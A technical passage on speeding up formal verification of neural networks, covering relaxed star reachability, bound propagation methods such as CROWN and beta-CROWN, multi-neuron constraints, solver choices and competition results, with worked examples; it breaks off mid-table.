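Bak and colleagues also tried their exact method on image networks with hundreds of inputs and thousands of neurons. It worked only when the permitted change to the image was small, and they consider exact enumeration the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths grows too quickly. Each linear program can also take longer with more inputs. Teuber and colleagues found that their solver was about ten times slower on digit classifiers with 64 inputs than on ACAS Xu with five. The number of constraints didn't explain the difference, so they suspect the number of inputs.

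## Solving only some of the programs and accepting looser bounds

If the filters leave many neurons unsettled, over-approximate analysis can skip the linear programs for some of them and build their triangles from the estimated bounds instead. The result stays sound because a triangle built from any valid bounds contains the whole ReLU graph over the neuron's range. But looser bounds make the triangles larger, so the analysis may fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

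Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*. Semantic segmentation networks label every pixel of an image, so they have many outputs. In an example from VeriVITAL's NNV tutorial *Semantic Segmentation*, the network computes 180,224 scores for a 128 × 128 image with 11 possible labels per pixel. Comparing the right label with the other ten at every pixel could take 163,840 linear programs at the output alone, whereas a classifier that gives the whole image one of ten labels needs nine.

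Partial results are also more useful in segmentation than in classification, where the analysis has only one label to prove. One of Tran and colleagues' robustness measures is the percentage of pixels whose labels the analysis can prove correct under attack. With looser bounds, the analysis may fail to prove some pixels' labels but still prove the rest.

### The relaxation factor

The user chooses a relaxation factor r between 0 and 1, which sets the share of programs to skip. For each ReLU layer, the analysis then

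1. estimates every neuron's range without a solver and settles the neurons that are clearly stable
2. ranks the m neurons that remain and picks (1 − r)m of them
3. solves two linear programs for each neuron it picked, which may show that some of these are stable too
4. builds triangles for the other neurons it picked from their exact bounds, and for the neurons it skipped from their estimated bounds.

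In NNV, a factor of 0 means solving every linear program during reachability analysis, and a factor of 1 means solving none. Even at 1, the star keeps all its triangles, and the final safety check still solves linear programs over them. VeriVITAL's tutorial uses 0.5 for a network that labels the pixels of images containing several handwritten digits.

Skipping linear programs shortens only the part of the analysis that bounds ReLUs. If that part takes 90% of the running time, skipping half the programs saves at most 45%, and if it takes 30%, at most 15%. Consistent with this, Tran and colleagues report significant savings on networks where ReLU layers take up most of the analysis time, including classifiers.

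They also found that some network designs are easier to verify. The best ones had few ReLU layers and used two affine operations, average pooling to shrink the image and transposed convolution to enlarge it again. These networks were accurate and more robust to attack.

### Choosing which neurons get programs

A natural way to rank the neurons is by the area of their estimated triangles, −lu/2. Suppose ten neurons remain unsettled and the factor is 0.5, so five of them get linear programs. The last two columns show the results the analysis would get for each neuron if it solved all the programs.

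| Neuron | Estimated range | Area | Exact range | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 to 4 | 12 | −4 to 3 | 6 |
| 2 | −5 to 4 | 10 | −4 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | −3 to 6 | 9 | −2 to 5 | 5 |
| 4 | −4 to 3 | 6 | −3 to −1 | stable |
| 5 | −2.5 to 4 | 5 | −1 to 4 | 2 |
| 6 | −8 to 1 | 4 | −6 to 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | −2 to 3 | 3 | −1 to 2 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 to 4 | 2 | 1 to 3 | stable |
| 9 | −3 to 1 | 1.5 | −2 to −0.5 | stable |
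| 10 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

Ranking by area selects neurons 1 to 5. Solving ten programs reduces the total area of these neurons from 42 to 17, and the skipped neurons keep their estimated total area of 11. The next table compares this choice with others.

| Neurons that get programs | Total area | Neurons left with triangles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 10 |
| Five whose ranges cross zero by the least | 45 | 8 |
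| Five at random (average) | 36.5 | 8.5 |
| Five with the widest ranges | 28.5 | 9 |
| Five with the largest triangles | 28 | 9 |
| All ten | 20 | 7 |

With half the programs, the area rule achieves 25 of the possible 33 units of reduction. But it skips neurons 8 and 9, which are stable, so the star gains two unnecessary variables and six unnecessary constraints. A rule that picks the neurons whose ranges barely cross zero (6 to 10 here) finds both but doesn't shrink the large triangles. An analyst with limited computer memory might still prefer that rule.

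(The star's existing constraints keep each neuron within its exact range, so the estimated areas somewhat overstate the error. The area also takes no account of how strongly a neuron affects the output. A large triangle does little harm if the next layer gives that neuron a weight near zero.)

### The delayed cost

Looser triangles in one layer widen the ranges in the next, so the filter settles fewer neurons there. Suppose a later layer has m unsettled neurons if the analysis solves every earlier program, and m′ if it skips some. Full analysis solves 2m programs in that layer, and relaxed analysis, which skips a fraction r of its programs, solves 2(1 − r)m′. Relaxed analysis therefore solves more programs in that layer when m′ exceeds m/(1 − r).

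With a factor of 0.5, the number of unsettled neurons has to double before this happens, but with a factor of 0.1 it only has to rise by just over 11%. A slight relaxation can therefore add more programs in later layers than it removes from earlier ones, while also making the result less precise.

The programs also get larger. Suppose relaxation with a factor of 0.5 leaves 50% more neurons unsettled in a later layer and gives the star 20% more variables. If solving time grows with the square of the number of variables, that layer takes 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.2² = 1.08 times as long as it would have without relaxation, even though 25% fewer programs have to be solved.

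Relaxation can also increase memory use, because each extra variable adds a generator. VeriVITAL lists five segmentation networks, with 5.5 to 65.9 million parameters, on which NNV's star method and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory. One has 8,294,400 outputs, so a generator at its output takes 66 MB in double precision. For such networks, the tutorial recommends conformal prediction, a statistical method whose guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

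### Looser bounds with a tight star

The error from skipping linear programs depends on how tight the replacement bounds are. The relaxed star (RStar) computes them without a solver by back-substitution, which traces each neuron's bounds back through the layers to the input. Choi, Ivashchenko and colleagues developed RStar in *Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks* (2023) for sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped activation functions.

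A star can enclose such a curve with up to four lines, and a linear program can use all of them to bound later neurons. Back-substitution can use only two, one above the curve and one below. The RStar4 version uses two lines to compute the bounds but keeps all four in the star so the final check can use them. RStar2 keeps only two lines in the star, and RStar0 keeps only a range for each neuron.

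In Choi and colleagues' worked example, a small tanh network with two inputs, linear programs bound the first output between −0.15 and 0.15, while back-substitution gives a looser range of −0.21 to 0.21. Both methods give the same range for the second output.

The table shows the time in seconds to check 100 images of handwritten digits with two tanh networks when each pixel can change by up to 0.01. The small network has 200 hidden neurons and the large one has 1,600. A dash means the method exceeded five hours.

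| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Full star, with linear programs | 1,960 | – |
| Two-line star, with linear programs | 2,313 | – |
| RStar4 | 26 | 2,490 |
| RStar2 | 13 | 1,453 |
| DeepPoly | 7 | 243 |
| RStar0 | 1.4 | 23 |

The two-line star with linear programs was as slow as the full star, but it proved at most one more of the digit images robust than RStar2 did. Linear programs therefore help little in bounding neurons unless the star contains constraints that back-substitution can't use.

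On the small networks, where the full star finished in time, it proved up to 17% more digit images robust than RStar4 did, but at most 1% more of the small colour photographs in CIFAR10. RStar4 proved up to 40% more images robust than DeepPoly. RStar0 was the fastest method and usually the least precise. It may have been faster than DeepPoly partly because of the software, since the two methods use very similar approximations but ran in different tools.

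Back-substitution also avoids a numerical problem in deep layers, where the outputs of sigmoid and tanh cluster near their limits and rounding errors can make a solver report that a non-empty star is empty.

The same approach should work for ReLUs, since a star can keep all three sides of each triangle while back-substitution uses only two lines. But ReLUs don't flatten out at both ends, so the measured speedups and losses may not apply to them.

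### Removing old predicate variables

Removing unneeded variables from the star also keeps later programs small. Each triangle zeroes its neuron's old entries in V, so if every neuron in a layer is unstable, the older variables disappear from V. The analysis can't simply delete them, because they still limit the values of β through the constraints.

Vkhkryan (2024), in *A Novel Reduction Method for Star Sets*, removes them with Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which rewrites each constraint on a variable as an upper or lower bound on it, then requires every lower bound to be at most every upper bound. Take the earlier pixel −1 + α, and suppose it is the only neuron in its layer. Its star has the constraints −2 ≤ α ≤ 2, β ≥ 0, β ≥ −1 + α and β ≤ 0.5 + 0.25α. Rearranging them gives

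- lower bounds on α: −2 and 4β − 2
- upper bounds on α: 2 and β + 1.

Pairing 4β − 2 with either upper bound gives β ≤ 1. The other two pairs add nothing new, and β ≥ 0 is unchanged. The result, 0 ≤ β ≤ 1, is the same range of outputs the star allowed before, but it uses one variable and two constraints instead of two variables and five constraints.

Vkhkryan's method can also remove variables that still appear in V, as long as the columns of V are linearly dependent. For example, if α₁ and α₂ affect every neuron only through their sum, a new variable equal to the sum can replace α₁, and elimination can then remove α₂. For a star over n neurons, n variables are always enough. In the worst-case ACAS Xu example, the programs for the sixth layer have 255 variables for 50 neurons, so 205 of them are unnecessary. An early layer of an image network has far more neurons than variables, so there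 may be nothing to remove.

The drawback is that eliminating a variable can add many constraints. If half of p constraints bound the variable from above and half from below, eliminating it replaces them with p²/4 new ones, so 100 constraints become 2,500. Many of these may be redundant, but finding the redundant ones takes time, and repeated elimination can make the number grow very quickly. Elimination also removes the link between inputs and outputs, so tracing an unsafe output back to its input requires keeping the original star.

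### Spending more on the early layers

Because loose bounds get worse with depth, it may be better to solve more of the programs in the early layers, where the programs are also smallest. In the worst-case ACAS Xu example, if solving time grows with the square of the number of variables, the first three layers take only about 10% of the total time. Solving every program in those layers and none in the last three would therefore save about 90% of the time, whereas a factor of 0.5 in every layer would skip the same number of programs but save only 50%.

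*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) replaces linear programs with mixed-integer programs that describe some or all of the ReLUs exactly. Each program takes longer to solve but gives tighter bounds, which can show that a neuron is always active or always inactive when a linear program would leave it unstable. Each neuron stabilized this way removes one 0-or-1 variable from the programs for later layers.

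SART (Sign-Absolute Reformulation Theory) further reduces the number of these 0-or-1 variables. Suppose a neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of two unstable ReLUs with inputs x₁ and x₂. Minimizing this expression makes y₁ as small as the constraints y₁ ≥ 0 and y₁ ≥ x₁ allow, which is exactly the ReLU's output. It also pushes y₂ upward, so only y₂ needs a 0-or-1 variable to keep it on the ReLU graph. For the maximum, only y₁ needs one. The two bounds therefore need two such variables in total instead of four.

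This works only for the ReLU layer directly before the neuron. Xu and colleagues prove that, assuming P ≠ NP, earlier layers still need one 0-or-1 variable per unstable neuron. Their verifier, LayerABS, works around this limit by moving through the network a few layers at a time, treating each layer as the last one and passing its tighter bounds forward.

LayerABS starts with DeepPoly. If that doesn't prove the network safe, it describes the last two layers exactly and keeps DeepPoly's linear constraints for the rest. It describes the whole network exactly only if this fails too.

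Xu and colleagues tested LayerABS on six fully connected networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 100 images per network and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. They compared it with MIPVerify, which gives every unstable neuron a 0-or-1 variable, and β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting. Each cell shows the number of timeouts and the average time in seconds, including timeouts.

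| Layers × neurons | LayerABS | MIPVerify | β-CROWN (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 13; 396 | 20; 600 | 53; 1,047 |
| 5 × 80 | 17; 449 | 30; 807 | 51; 1,046 |
| 6 × 100 | 17; 440 | 34; 925 | 49; 990 |
| 9 × 100 | 16; 459 | 33; 964 | 55; 1,111 |
| 10 × 80 | 10; 282 | 23; 675 | 42; 845 |
| 9 × 200 | 25; 777 | 47; 1,199 | 41; 830 |

LayerABS had the fewest timeouts on every network, but its time advantage over β-CROWN fell to 6% on the largest one. Even that network has only 1,800 neurons, so the results are weak evidence about performance on networks the size of VGG19.

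Most of the gain over MIPVerify seems to come from working in stages. When Xu and colleagues put the standard encoding back into LayerABS, its average time on the smallest network rose only from 396 to 424 seconds, compared with 600 for MIPVerify. On the 6 × 100 network, DeepPoly proved 32 images safe and the partly exact stage proved another 49, while the fully exact stage settled only two.

A version without the fully exact stage described three layers exactly instead of two and stopped each mixed-integer program after 30 seconds. A solver that stops early can still return a valid but looser bound. This version proved more images safe than the complete verifier on four of the six networks, including 86 instead of 75 on the largest, and its average time was lower on all six. However, it can't prove that a network is unsafe, so on the smallest network it would leave undecided the 12 images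 for which the complete verifier found a successful attack.

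## Replacing linear programs with propagated bounds

The relaxed star method of Choi and colleagues uses back-substitution to bound neurons but still solves linear programs in its final check. Bound propagation uses back-substitution for that check too, so it needs no LP solver. It bounds chosen quantities instead of computing a reachable set, but these bounds are enough to prove that the right label always scores highest. The best-known versions are CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), which work in much the same way.

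### Substituting backwards

Bound propagation encloses each ReLU between two lines. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, the output y satisfies

az ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any a between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the upper side of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin with slope a. DeepPoly sets a to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines, so it uses 0 when −l is larger than u. For a stable neuron, both lines coincide with the ReLU.

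To find a lower bound on some later quantity, the analysis

1. writes it as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs
2. replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line
3. rewrites the result in terms of the outputs one layer further back, and repeats until only the network's inputs remain
4. takes the minimum over the input box, which is a simple sum.

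An upper bound works the same way with the two kinds of line swapped.

Take the two-neuron layer from the earlier sections, with x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 4. Its neurons are z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 6, which ranges from −6 to 2, and z₂ = 4x₁ + x₂ − 11, which ranges from −11 to 1. Let a second layer compute f = y₁ − y₂ from the two ReLU outputs. For a lower bound on f, the analysis needs the lower line of y₁, which is 0 under DeepPoly's rule, and the upper line of y₂, which is (z₂ + 11)/12. Substituting gives

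f ≥ 0 − (4x₁ + x₂)/12.

The right side is smallest at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, so f is at least −1. A linear program with a triangle for each neuron gives a tighter bound of −10/12, or about −0.83, attained at x₁ = x₂ = 2. The true minimum is 0.

Each substitution is a matrix product, much like running the network in reverse, so a GPU can bound many neurons at once. The same procedure, applied layer by layer from the first, supplies the pre-activation bounds that the lines need. For a network of K layers with at most n neurons each, Xiao and colleagues give the total time as order K²n³, so doubling the depth takes about four times as long. In the earlier ACAS Xu estimate with q = 2, doubling the depth made the linear programs about nine times slower.

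### One lower line instead of two

The triangle has two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and a linear program can use both. Back-substitution has to replace y with a single expression, so it can keep only one lower line for the whole input box. The choice of slope for y₁ changes the bound on f considerably:

| Slope a | Lower bound on f at (x₁, x₂) | Worst input | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x₁/3 − x₂/12 | (2, 4) | −1 |
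| 1 | 5x₁/3 + 11x₂/12 − 6 | (0, 0) | −6 |
| 1/12 | −x₁/6 − 1/2 | x₁ = 2, any x₂ | −0.83 |

With slope 0, the worst input gives z₁ = 2, where the true output y₁ is also 2 but the line allows y₁ = 0. With slope 1, the worst input gives z₁ = −6, and the line allows y₁ = −6 although a ReLU's output is never negative. The linear program avoids both errors because it applies both constraints everywhere.

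A lower bound y ≥ az with slope a between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower sides, with weight a on y ≥ z and weight 1 − a on y ≥ 0. In this example, a = 1/12 cancels x₂ and gives the same bound as the linear program.

### Tuning the slopes

α-CROWN looks for the best slopes by gradient steps. In the example, the derivative of the bound with respect to a is the value of z₁ at the worst input. At a = 0 this is 2, so raising a to 0.04 raises the bound by 0.08, from −1 to −0.92. Another step of the same size gives a = 0.08 and a bound of −0.84. A third goes too far: at a = 0.12 the bound falls to −0.91, and the worst input moves to (2, 0), where z₁ is −2. The derivative is now negative and the next step reduces a again. Smaller steps then approach 1/12.

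After each step, the method clips each slope to the range from 0 to 1. Every slope in this range gives a sound bound, so the analysis can stop at any time. Each bound can also have its own slopes. The upper bound on f, for example, depends on the lower line of y₂, and changing that line's slope from 0 to 1/8 reduces the bound from 2 to 1.875.

The slopes play the same role as the multipliers of the dual program described earlier. Xu and colleagues, in *Fast and Complete*, credit Salman and colleagues with showing that bound propagation with the best slopes gives exactly the optimum of a triangle-based linear program, provided both methods use the same fixed pre-activation bounds for every hidden neuron and no neuron has been split. If gradient steps stop short of the best slopes, the bound is looser but still sound.

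Tuning can also beat that linear program, because the slopes affect the pre-activation bounds of later layers as well as the final bound. To see how, add a second hidden layer to the example, with

v₁ = y₁ − y₂ + 0.9 and v₂ = y₁ − y₂ + 1,

and let the network's output be g = ReLU(v₂) − ReLU(v₁). Since y₁ − y₂ is never negative, v₁ and v₂ are always positive, and g is always 0.1.

With slope 0 for y₁, the bound f ≥ −1 gives v₁ ≥ −0.1 and v₂ ≥ 0. The analysis therefore treats v₁ as unstable and encloses it in a triangle. A linear program built from these bounds proves only that g is at least about 0.006. Changing the slope to 1/12 raises the lower bound on v₁ to 0.07, which proves that v₁ is stable. The triangle is then no longer needed, and g is exactly 0.1. The linear program can't make this adjustment, because treating l and u as variables would make its constraints nonlinear.

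This advantage is relative to a linear program with loose, fixed bounds. Solving a separate program for the lower bound on v₁, as star methods do, would also have shown that the neuron is stable. Tighter pre-activation bounds always give a smaller triangle, so if every bound in every layer comes from its own linear program, no choice of slopes can give tighter bounds. Earlier verifiers often avoided solving so many programs by bounding the hidden neurons with a faster method and using a linear program only for the output.

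Xu and colleagues plot both kinds of bound for one such problem. When a simple rule set the slopes, bound propagation gave much looser bounds than the linear program, but after some gradient steps its bounds became tighter. A new linear program built from the tuned bounds gave only slightly tighter bounds than these.

(An implementer should note that their formula for the tuned bounds takes the minimum over the slopes for the lower bound and the maximum for the upper one. This would select the worst slopes. The two should be the other way round.)

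### Splitting without an LP solver

Verifiers make bound propagation complete by combining it with branch and bound. They split the problem at an unstable neuron, bound each piece, discard the pieces they can prove safe, and split the rest again. A split makes the chosen ReLU linear in each piece, but back-substitution ends by minimizing over the whole input box, including inputs outside the piece.

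In the two-neuron example, both ReLUs are linear where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, and f equals z₁, so its minimum there is 0. But back-substitution minimises 2x₁ + x₂ − 6 over the full box and returns −6, with no neuron left to split. Where z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, it returns −1, although no input satisfies both constraints. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound is incomplete if it relies on this kind of bound propagation alone.

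They restore completeness with a small number of linear programs. Their verifier calls the solver when it has split every unstable neuron or when the number of unsettled pieces reaches the limit they chose, 12,000. They prove that the method is complete if linear programs detect every empty piece that cannot be split further.

β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, includes the split constraints in the propagated bound instead. It gives each constraint a multiplier β ≥ 0 and adds a term that can only loosen the bound inside the piece. Outside the piece, the same term can tighten the bound, which reduces the influence of inputs that don't belong there.

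In the piece where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, subtracting βz₁ can only lower f, so

f ≥ z₁ − βz₁.

With β = 1 the right side is 0, which is the exact minimum. The multipliers can also tighten the bounds of other neurons. Where z₁ ≤ 0, subtracting βz₁ can only raise z₂, and with β = 1 this gives

z₂ ≤ (4x₁ + x₂ − 11) − (2x₁ + x₂ − 6) = 2x₁ − 5 ≤ −1.

The linear program in the first worked example gave the same bound, so both ReLUs output zero in this piece and f is 0.

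Multipliers can even reveal an empty piece. Where z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, f equals −z₂. Giving the first constraint the multiplier k and the second k − 1 yields

f ≥ k(z₁ − z₂) = k(5 − 2x₁) ≥ k, for any k ≥ 1.

If a piece's lower bound can grow without limit, the piece contains no inputs. In the last piece, where both neurons are positive, f is 5 − 2x₁, which is at least 1. The smallest bound over all the pieces is therefore 0, the true minimum.

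Gradient steps tune the β multipliers together with the slopes. For fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes and multipliers reach the optimum of the linear program with the split constraints. Any other allowed values still give a sound bound.

### Speed-ups and competition results

Xu and colleagues compared their 2021 verifier with verifiers that use linear programs to bound each piece. Each verifier had one hour per problem to determine whether small pixel changes could make a CIFAR10 classifier choose a particular wrong label. Each cell shows the average time in seconds and the share of problems that timed out.

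| Problems | LPs, simple splitting rule | LPs, learned splitting rule | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 523; 0% | 207; 0% | 12; 0% |
| Base network, medium | 1,335; 0% | 638; 0.4% | 42; 0% |
| Base network, hard | 2,875; 35% | 1,255; 16% | 634; 13% |
| Wide network | 3,326; 50% | 1,642; 19% | 375; 9% |
| Deep network | 2,855; 54% | 1,846; 18% | 82; 2% |

Bound propagation was 4 to 44 times faster than linear programs with the simple splitting rule and 2 to 23 times faster than those with the learned rule. On the easy problems, it went through 2,589 pieces on average, compared with 585 for linear programs with the simple rule, but handled each piece almost 200 times faster. It could process 400 pieces of the base network in one batch.

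The GPU accounts for part of this gain. Another GPU method that avoids linear programs took 628 seconds on the hard problems, about the same as bound propagation, but it took 230 seconds on the deep network, where bound propagation took 82.

The same line of work led to α,β-CROWN, which won the international verification competition each year from 2021 to 2023. It won again in 2025 with 1,567 points across 16 benchmarks, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the best tools seem to be converging on GPU bound propagation with branch and bound.

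α,β-CROWN also won in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track and scored 2,344 points. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers wrote mostly with an AI coding assistant over two months, came close with 2,279. It combines slope tuning and branch and bound with several other methods, including stars and mixed-integer programs. NNV, which relies mainly on stars, came fifth.

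The 2026 results also suggest how much bound propagation can prove without splitting. An entrant called SuperSimple first searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops there. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, though it ran without a GPU. The share varied widely by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
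| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0 | 127 |

The CIFAR-100 result is partly a matter of selection, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could prove.

The leading tools still make some use of solvers. α,β-CROWN solves mixed-integer programs for smaller networks, using pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN, and NeuralSAT solves linear programs with the commercial solver Gurobi.

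### Linear bounds for max-pooling

A max-pooling output depends on several entries, so each of its linear bounds is a weighted sum of entries plus a constant. A star can keep a separate lower constraint for every entry in the window, but back-substitution needs a single lower bound. Any entry is a valid lower bound because it never exceeds the maximum, and so is any weighted average of the entries. A ReLU is the special case with entries z and 0, where the slope a of the lower bound is the weight on z. Gradient steps could therefore tune the weights in a pooling window as they tune the slope of a ReLU.

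MaxLin, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2024, uses the entry whose range has the highest midpoint as the lower bound. In the earlier window with entries 4 + α and 3, where α ranges from −2 to 2, the midpoints are 4 and 3, so the lower bound is 4 + α. This bound is below the true maximum only when α < −1, and the area between the bound and the maximum is 0.5. With 3 as the lower bound, the area would be 4.5.

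For the upper bound, MaxLin uses the sloped line through the two highest upper bounds, uf and us. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the pooling layer follows a ReLU layer, no other linear upper bound leaves less volume when the two layers are taken together. The argument below shows why, assuming all the ReLUs in the window are unstable.

The volume under a linear function over a box depends only on its height at the centre. Each ReLU output ranges from 0 to its own upper bound. At the corner of this box where the first entry is uf and the others are 0, any valid upper bound must be at least uf. At the opposite corner, where the first entry is 0 and the others take their highest values, it must be at least us. The centre is halfway between these corners, so the height there must be at least (uf + us)/2, which is exactly the height of MaxLin's line. The upper lines of the ReLUs map the centre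 of their own input box to this centre, so the result holds for both layers together. (The published proof omits the line's constant term and arrives at uf/2, which is too low whenever us is positive, but its conclusion is correct.)

Xiao and colleagues' largest reported gain with MaxLin was on a five-layer digit classifier, which they proved robust to pixel changes of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for CNN-Cert, an earlier verifier. The gain over 3DCertify, which uses a slower geometric method to search for a good upper bound, was at most 40%, and on one network MaxLin did 1.4% worse. MaxLin was up to five times faster than 3DCertify and took about as long as DeepPoly. Most of these comparisons used only ten images per network. Large networks are still slow to verify even without linear programs, and one with about 700,000 neurons took around three hours per image.

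CAPM (2024), the ReLU-rewriting method of Bai and colleagues, bounds its ReLUs with a backward pass that extends earlier work by Wong and Kolter. It chooses the slopes by a fixed rule, so tuning them might tighten its bounds. Its running time stays nearly constant as the permitted pixel change grows, because the size of the backward pass doesn't depend on how many neurons are unstable. The running time is on the order of W²NK, where W is the width of the widest layer, N the number of neurons and K the size of a pooling window.

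The next table compares CAPM with DeepPoly and PRIMA on digit classifiers with max-pooling. Each cell gives the share of images proved robust and the average time per image in seconds.

| Network | Pixel change | CAPM | DeepPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.03 | 65%; 1.1 | 40%; 9.5 | 79%; 230 |
| Small, trained against attacks | 0.04 | 84%; 2.0 | 53%; 8.2 | 85%; 150 |
| Medium, trained against attacks | 0.04 | 89%; 4.6 | 87%; 11 | 93%; 59 |
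| Large | 0.01 | 73%; 338 | 86%; 1,493 | 86%; 5,560 |

CAPM was the fastest of the three on all four networks, but on the large one it proved fewer images robust than DeepPoly. It did much better on colour images, proving 87.5% robust on a small CIFAR10 network with a pixel change of 0.0024, compared with 25% for DeepPoly and 26% for PRIMA.

Bai and colleagues also report large gains over α,β-CROWN, such as 95% against 37% on one network. However, they counted every image that triggered branching as unproved because of the memory and time branching took. Their figures therefore compare CAPM with only the first stage of α,β-CROWN.

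### The convex relaxation barrier

All methods that relax one ReLU at a time share a limit, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. The triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU, so none of these methods can beat a linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable neuron and the tightest bounds such programs can provide. Salman and colleagues' cluster study, described earlier, measured the gap between this limit and what attacks can achieve.

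In the two-neuron example, the limit is f ≥ −0.83. The pre-activation bounds are already exact and the slope 1/12 matches the linear program, so further tuning can't help. Splitting can tighten the bound because it replaces a triangle with two exact pieces. Adding constraints that involve several neurons at once can also tighten it.

The true outputs of the two ReLUs all satisfy y₂ ≤ y₁/2. Adding this constraint gives

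f = y₁ − y₂ ≥ 2y₂ − y₂ = y₂ ≥ 0,

which is the exact minimum, without any split. It rules out the false output (0, 0.83) that the separate triangles allow.

Such constraints are hard to find because they depend on the joint shape of the neurons' outputs, and k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ sign patterns. PRIMA approximates this shape. In the comparison above, it proved almost twice as many images robust as DeepPoly on the first small network, but took 24 times as long. On the large network, it took almost four times as long and proved no more images robust. Xiao and colleagues note that the number of constraints in multi-neuron methods grows exponentially in the worst case.

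MaxLin was also tested on 100 CIFAR10 images, first with separate ReLU bounds and then with multi-neuron constraints on the ReLUs. The table shows MaxLin's largest advantages over three verifiers at five sizes of pixel change.

| Compared with | Extra images proved, separate | Speed-up, separate | Extra images proved, multi-neuron | Speed-up, multi-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 9.1 points | 96.5× | 15.2 points | 9.5× |
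| MN-BaB | 9.1 points | 14.1× | 15.2 points | about the same speed |
| ERAN with multi-neuron constraints | 3.0 points | 23.8× | 6.1 points | 1.9× |

Multi-neuron constraints made MaxLin more precise but roughly ten times slower. All the percentages are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the network classified only 33 of the images correctly. If so, an advantage of 9.1 points amounts to three images.

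Bound propagation can also use multi-neuron constraints without an LP solver. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that every true solution satisfies, and it may involve several neurons. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes through two extensions, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. Each constraint can have a multiplier, as in β-CROWN. In the example, y₁ − 2y₂ is never negative, and subtracting it from f leaves y₂, so a multiplier of 1 gives f ≥ 0.

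## Making each remaining program cheaper

Star methods still have to solve the linear programs that remain after filtering. In over-approximate analysis, all the programs for a layer have the same constraints, Cα ≤ d, and only the objective Vᵢα changes from neuron to neuron. A solver that starts each program from scratch therefore repeats a lot of work.

### Warm starts, parallel solving and the choice of solver

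The simplex method can start each program at the corner where the previous one ended, which is called a warm start. The constraints haven't changed, so that corner is still in the set and the solver doesn't have to search for a first feasible point. In the first worked example, the set was the box from −1 to 1 cut by α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, and 4α₁ + 2α₂ reached its maximum at (1, 0). If the next neuron's objective is 3α₁ + α₂, the solver only has to confirm that the maximum is at the same corner. If the objective is α₁ + 2α₂, the maximum is one step away, at (0, 1).

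A split changes the constraints instead. The old corner may now be outside the set, but the old dual multipliers, with a zero added for the new row, are still valid, so the dual simplex method can start from them. Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026), in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, write that the simplex method seems unbeatable at restarting after such small changes.

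Separate processor cores can solve a layer's programs at the same time, but each extra core helps less than the last. When Blin and colleagues solved batches of related programs from three families of planning problems, going from 8 to 32 threads made the solver 2.1 to 2.6 times faster, not the 4 times that perfect scaling would give. Using 64 threads on the 56-core machine made it almost no faster than 32.

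The choice of solver also matters. NNV's *LP Solvers & Configuration* ranks its three options by speed, without timings:

| Solver | Licence | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| linprog | part of MATLAB's Optimization Toolbox | baseline |
| GLPK | open source, included with NNV | faster |
| Gurobi | commercial, free for academic use | fastest |

NNV's developers use Gurobi for the verification competition. NNV can also switch solvers automatically, so anyone timing it should check which solver ran. nnenum uses GLPK, and its developers added Gurobi as an option for *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

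### Why a GPU needs a different algorithm

A GPU is fast when it can apply the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. Each step of the simplex method depends on the result of the last, so the steps have to run in order. *Fit-LRP* (2026) presents an exact method for verifying control systems and attributes the method's lack of GPU support to the "CPU-centric" nature of linear programming. Ladner and colleagues report that only one of NNV's methods used a GPU in the 2026 competition.

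General solvers also ignore the structure of the network. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* that these solvers often treat a convolution as an arbitrary matrix, although deep-learning software has much faster routines for it.

First-order methods suit a GPU better than the simplex method does. They take many more steps, but each step needs only matrix products and elementwise operations.

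### Lagrangian decomposition

Bunel and colleagues start from the linear program for a whole network, which relaxes each unstable ReLU to a triangle. They give every pre-activation value z two copies, one for the affine layer that computes it and one for the ReLU that uses it. Requiring the copies to be equal would give an equivalent program. The method instead lets them differ and adds each difference, weighted by a multiplier ρ, to the objective. This splits the program into small pieces that can be solved separately.

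Take the two-neuron example again, where f = y₁ − y₂, z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 6 and z₂ = 4x₁ + x₂ − 11. With prices ρ₁ = −0.05 and ρ₂ = 0.1, the pieces are:

| Piece | Expression to minimise | Minimum | Values at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
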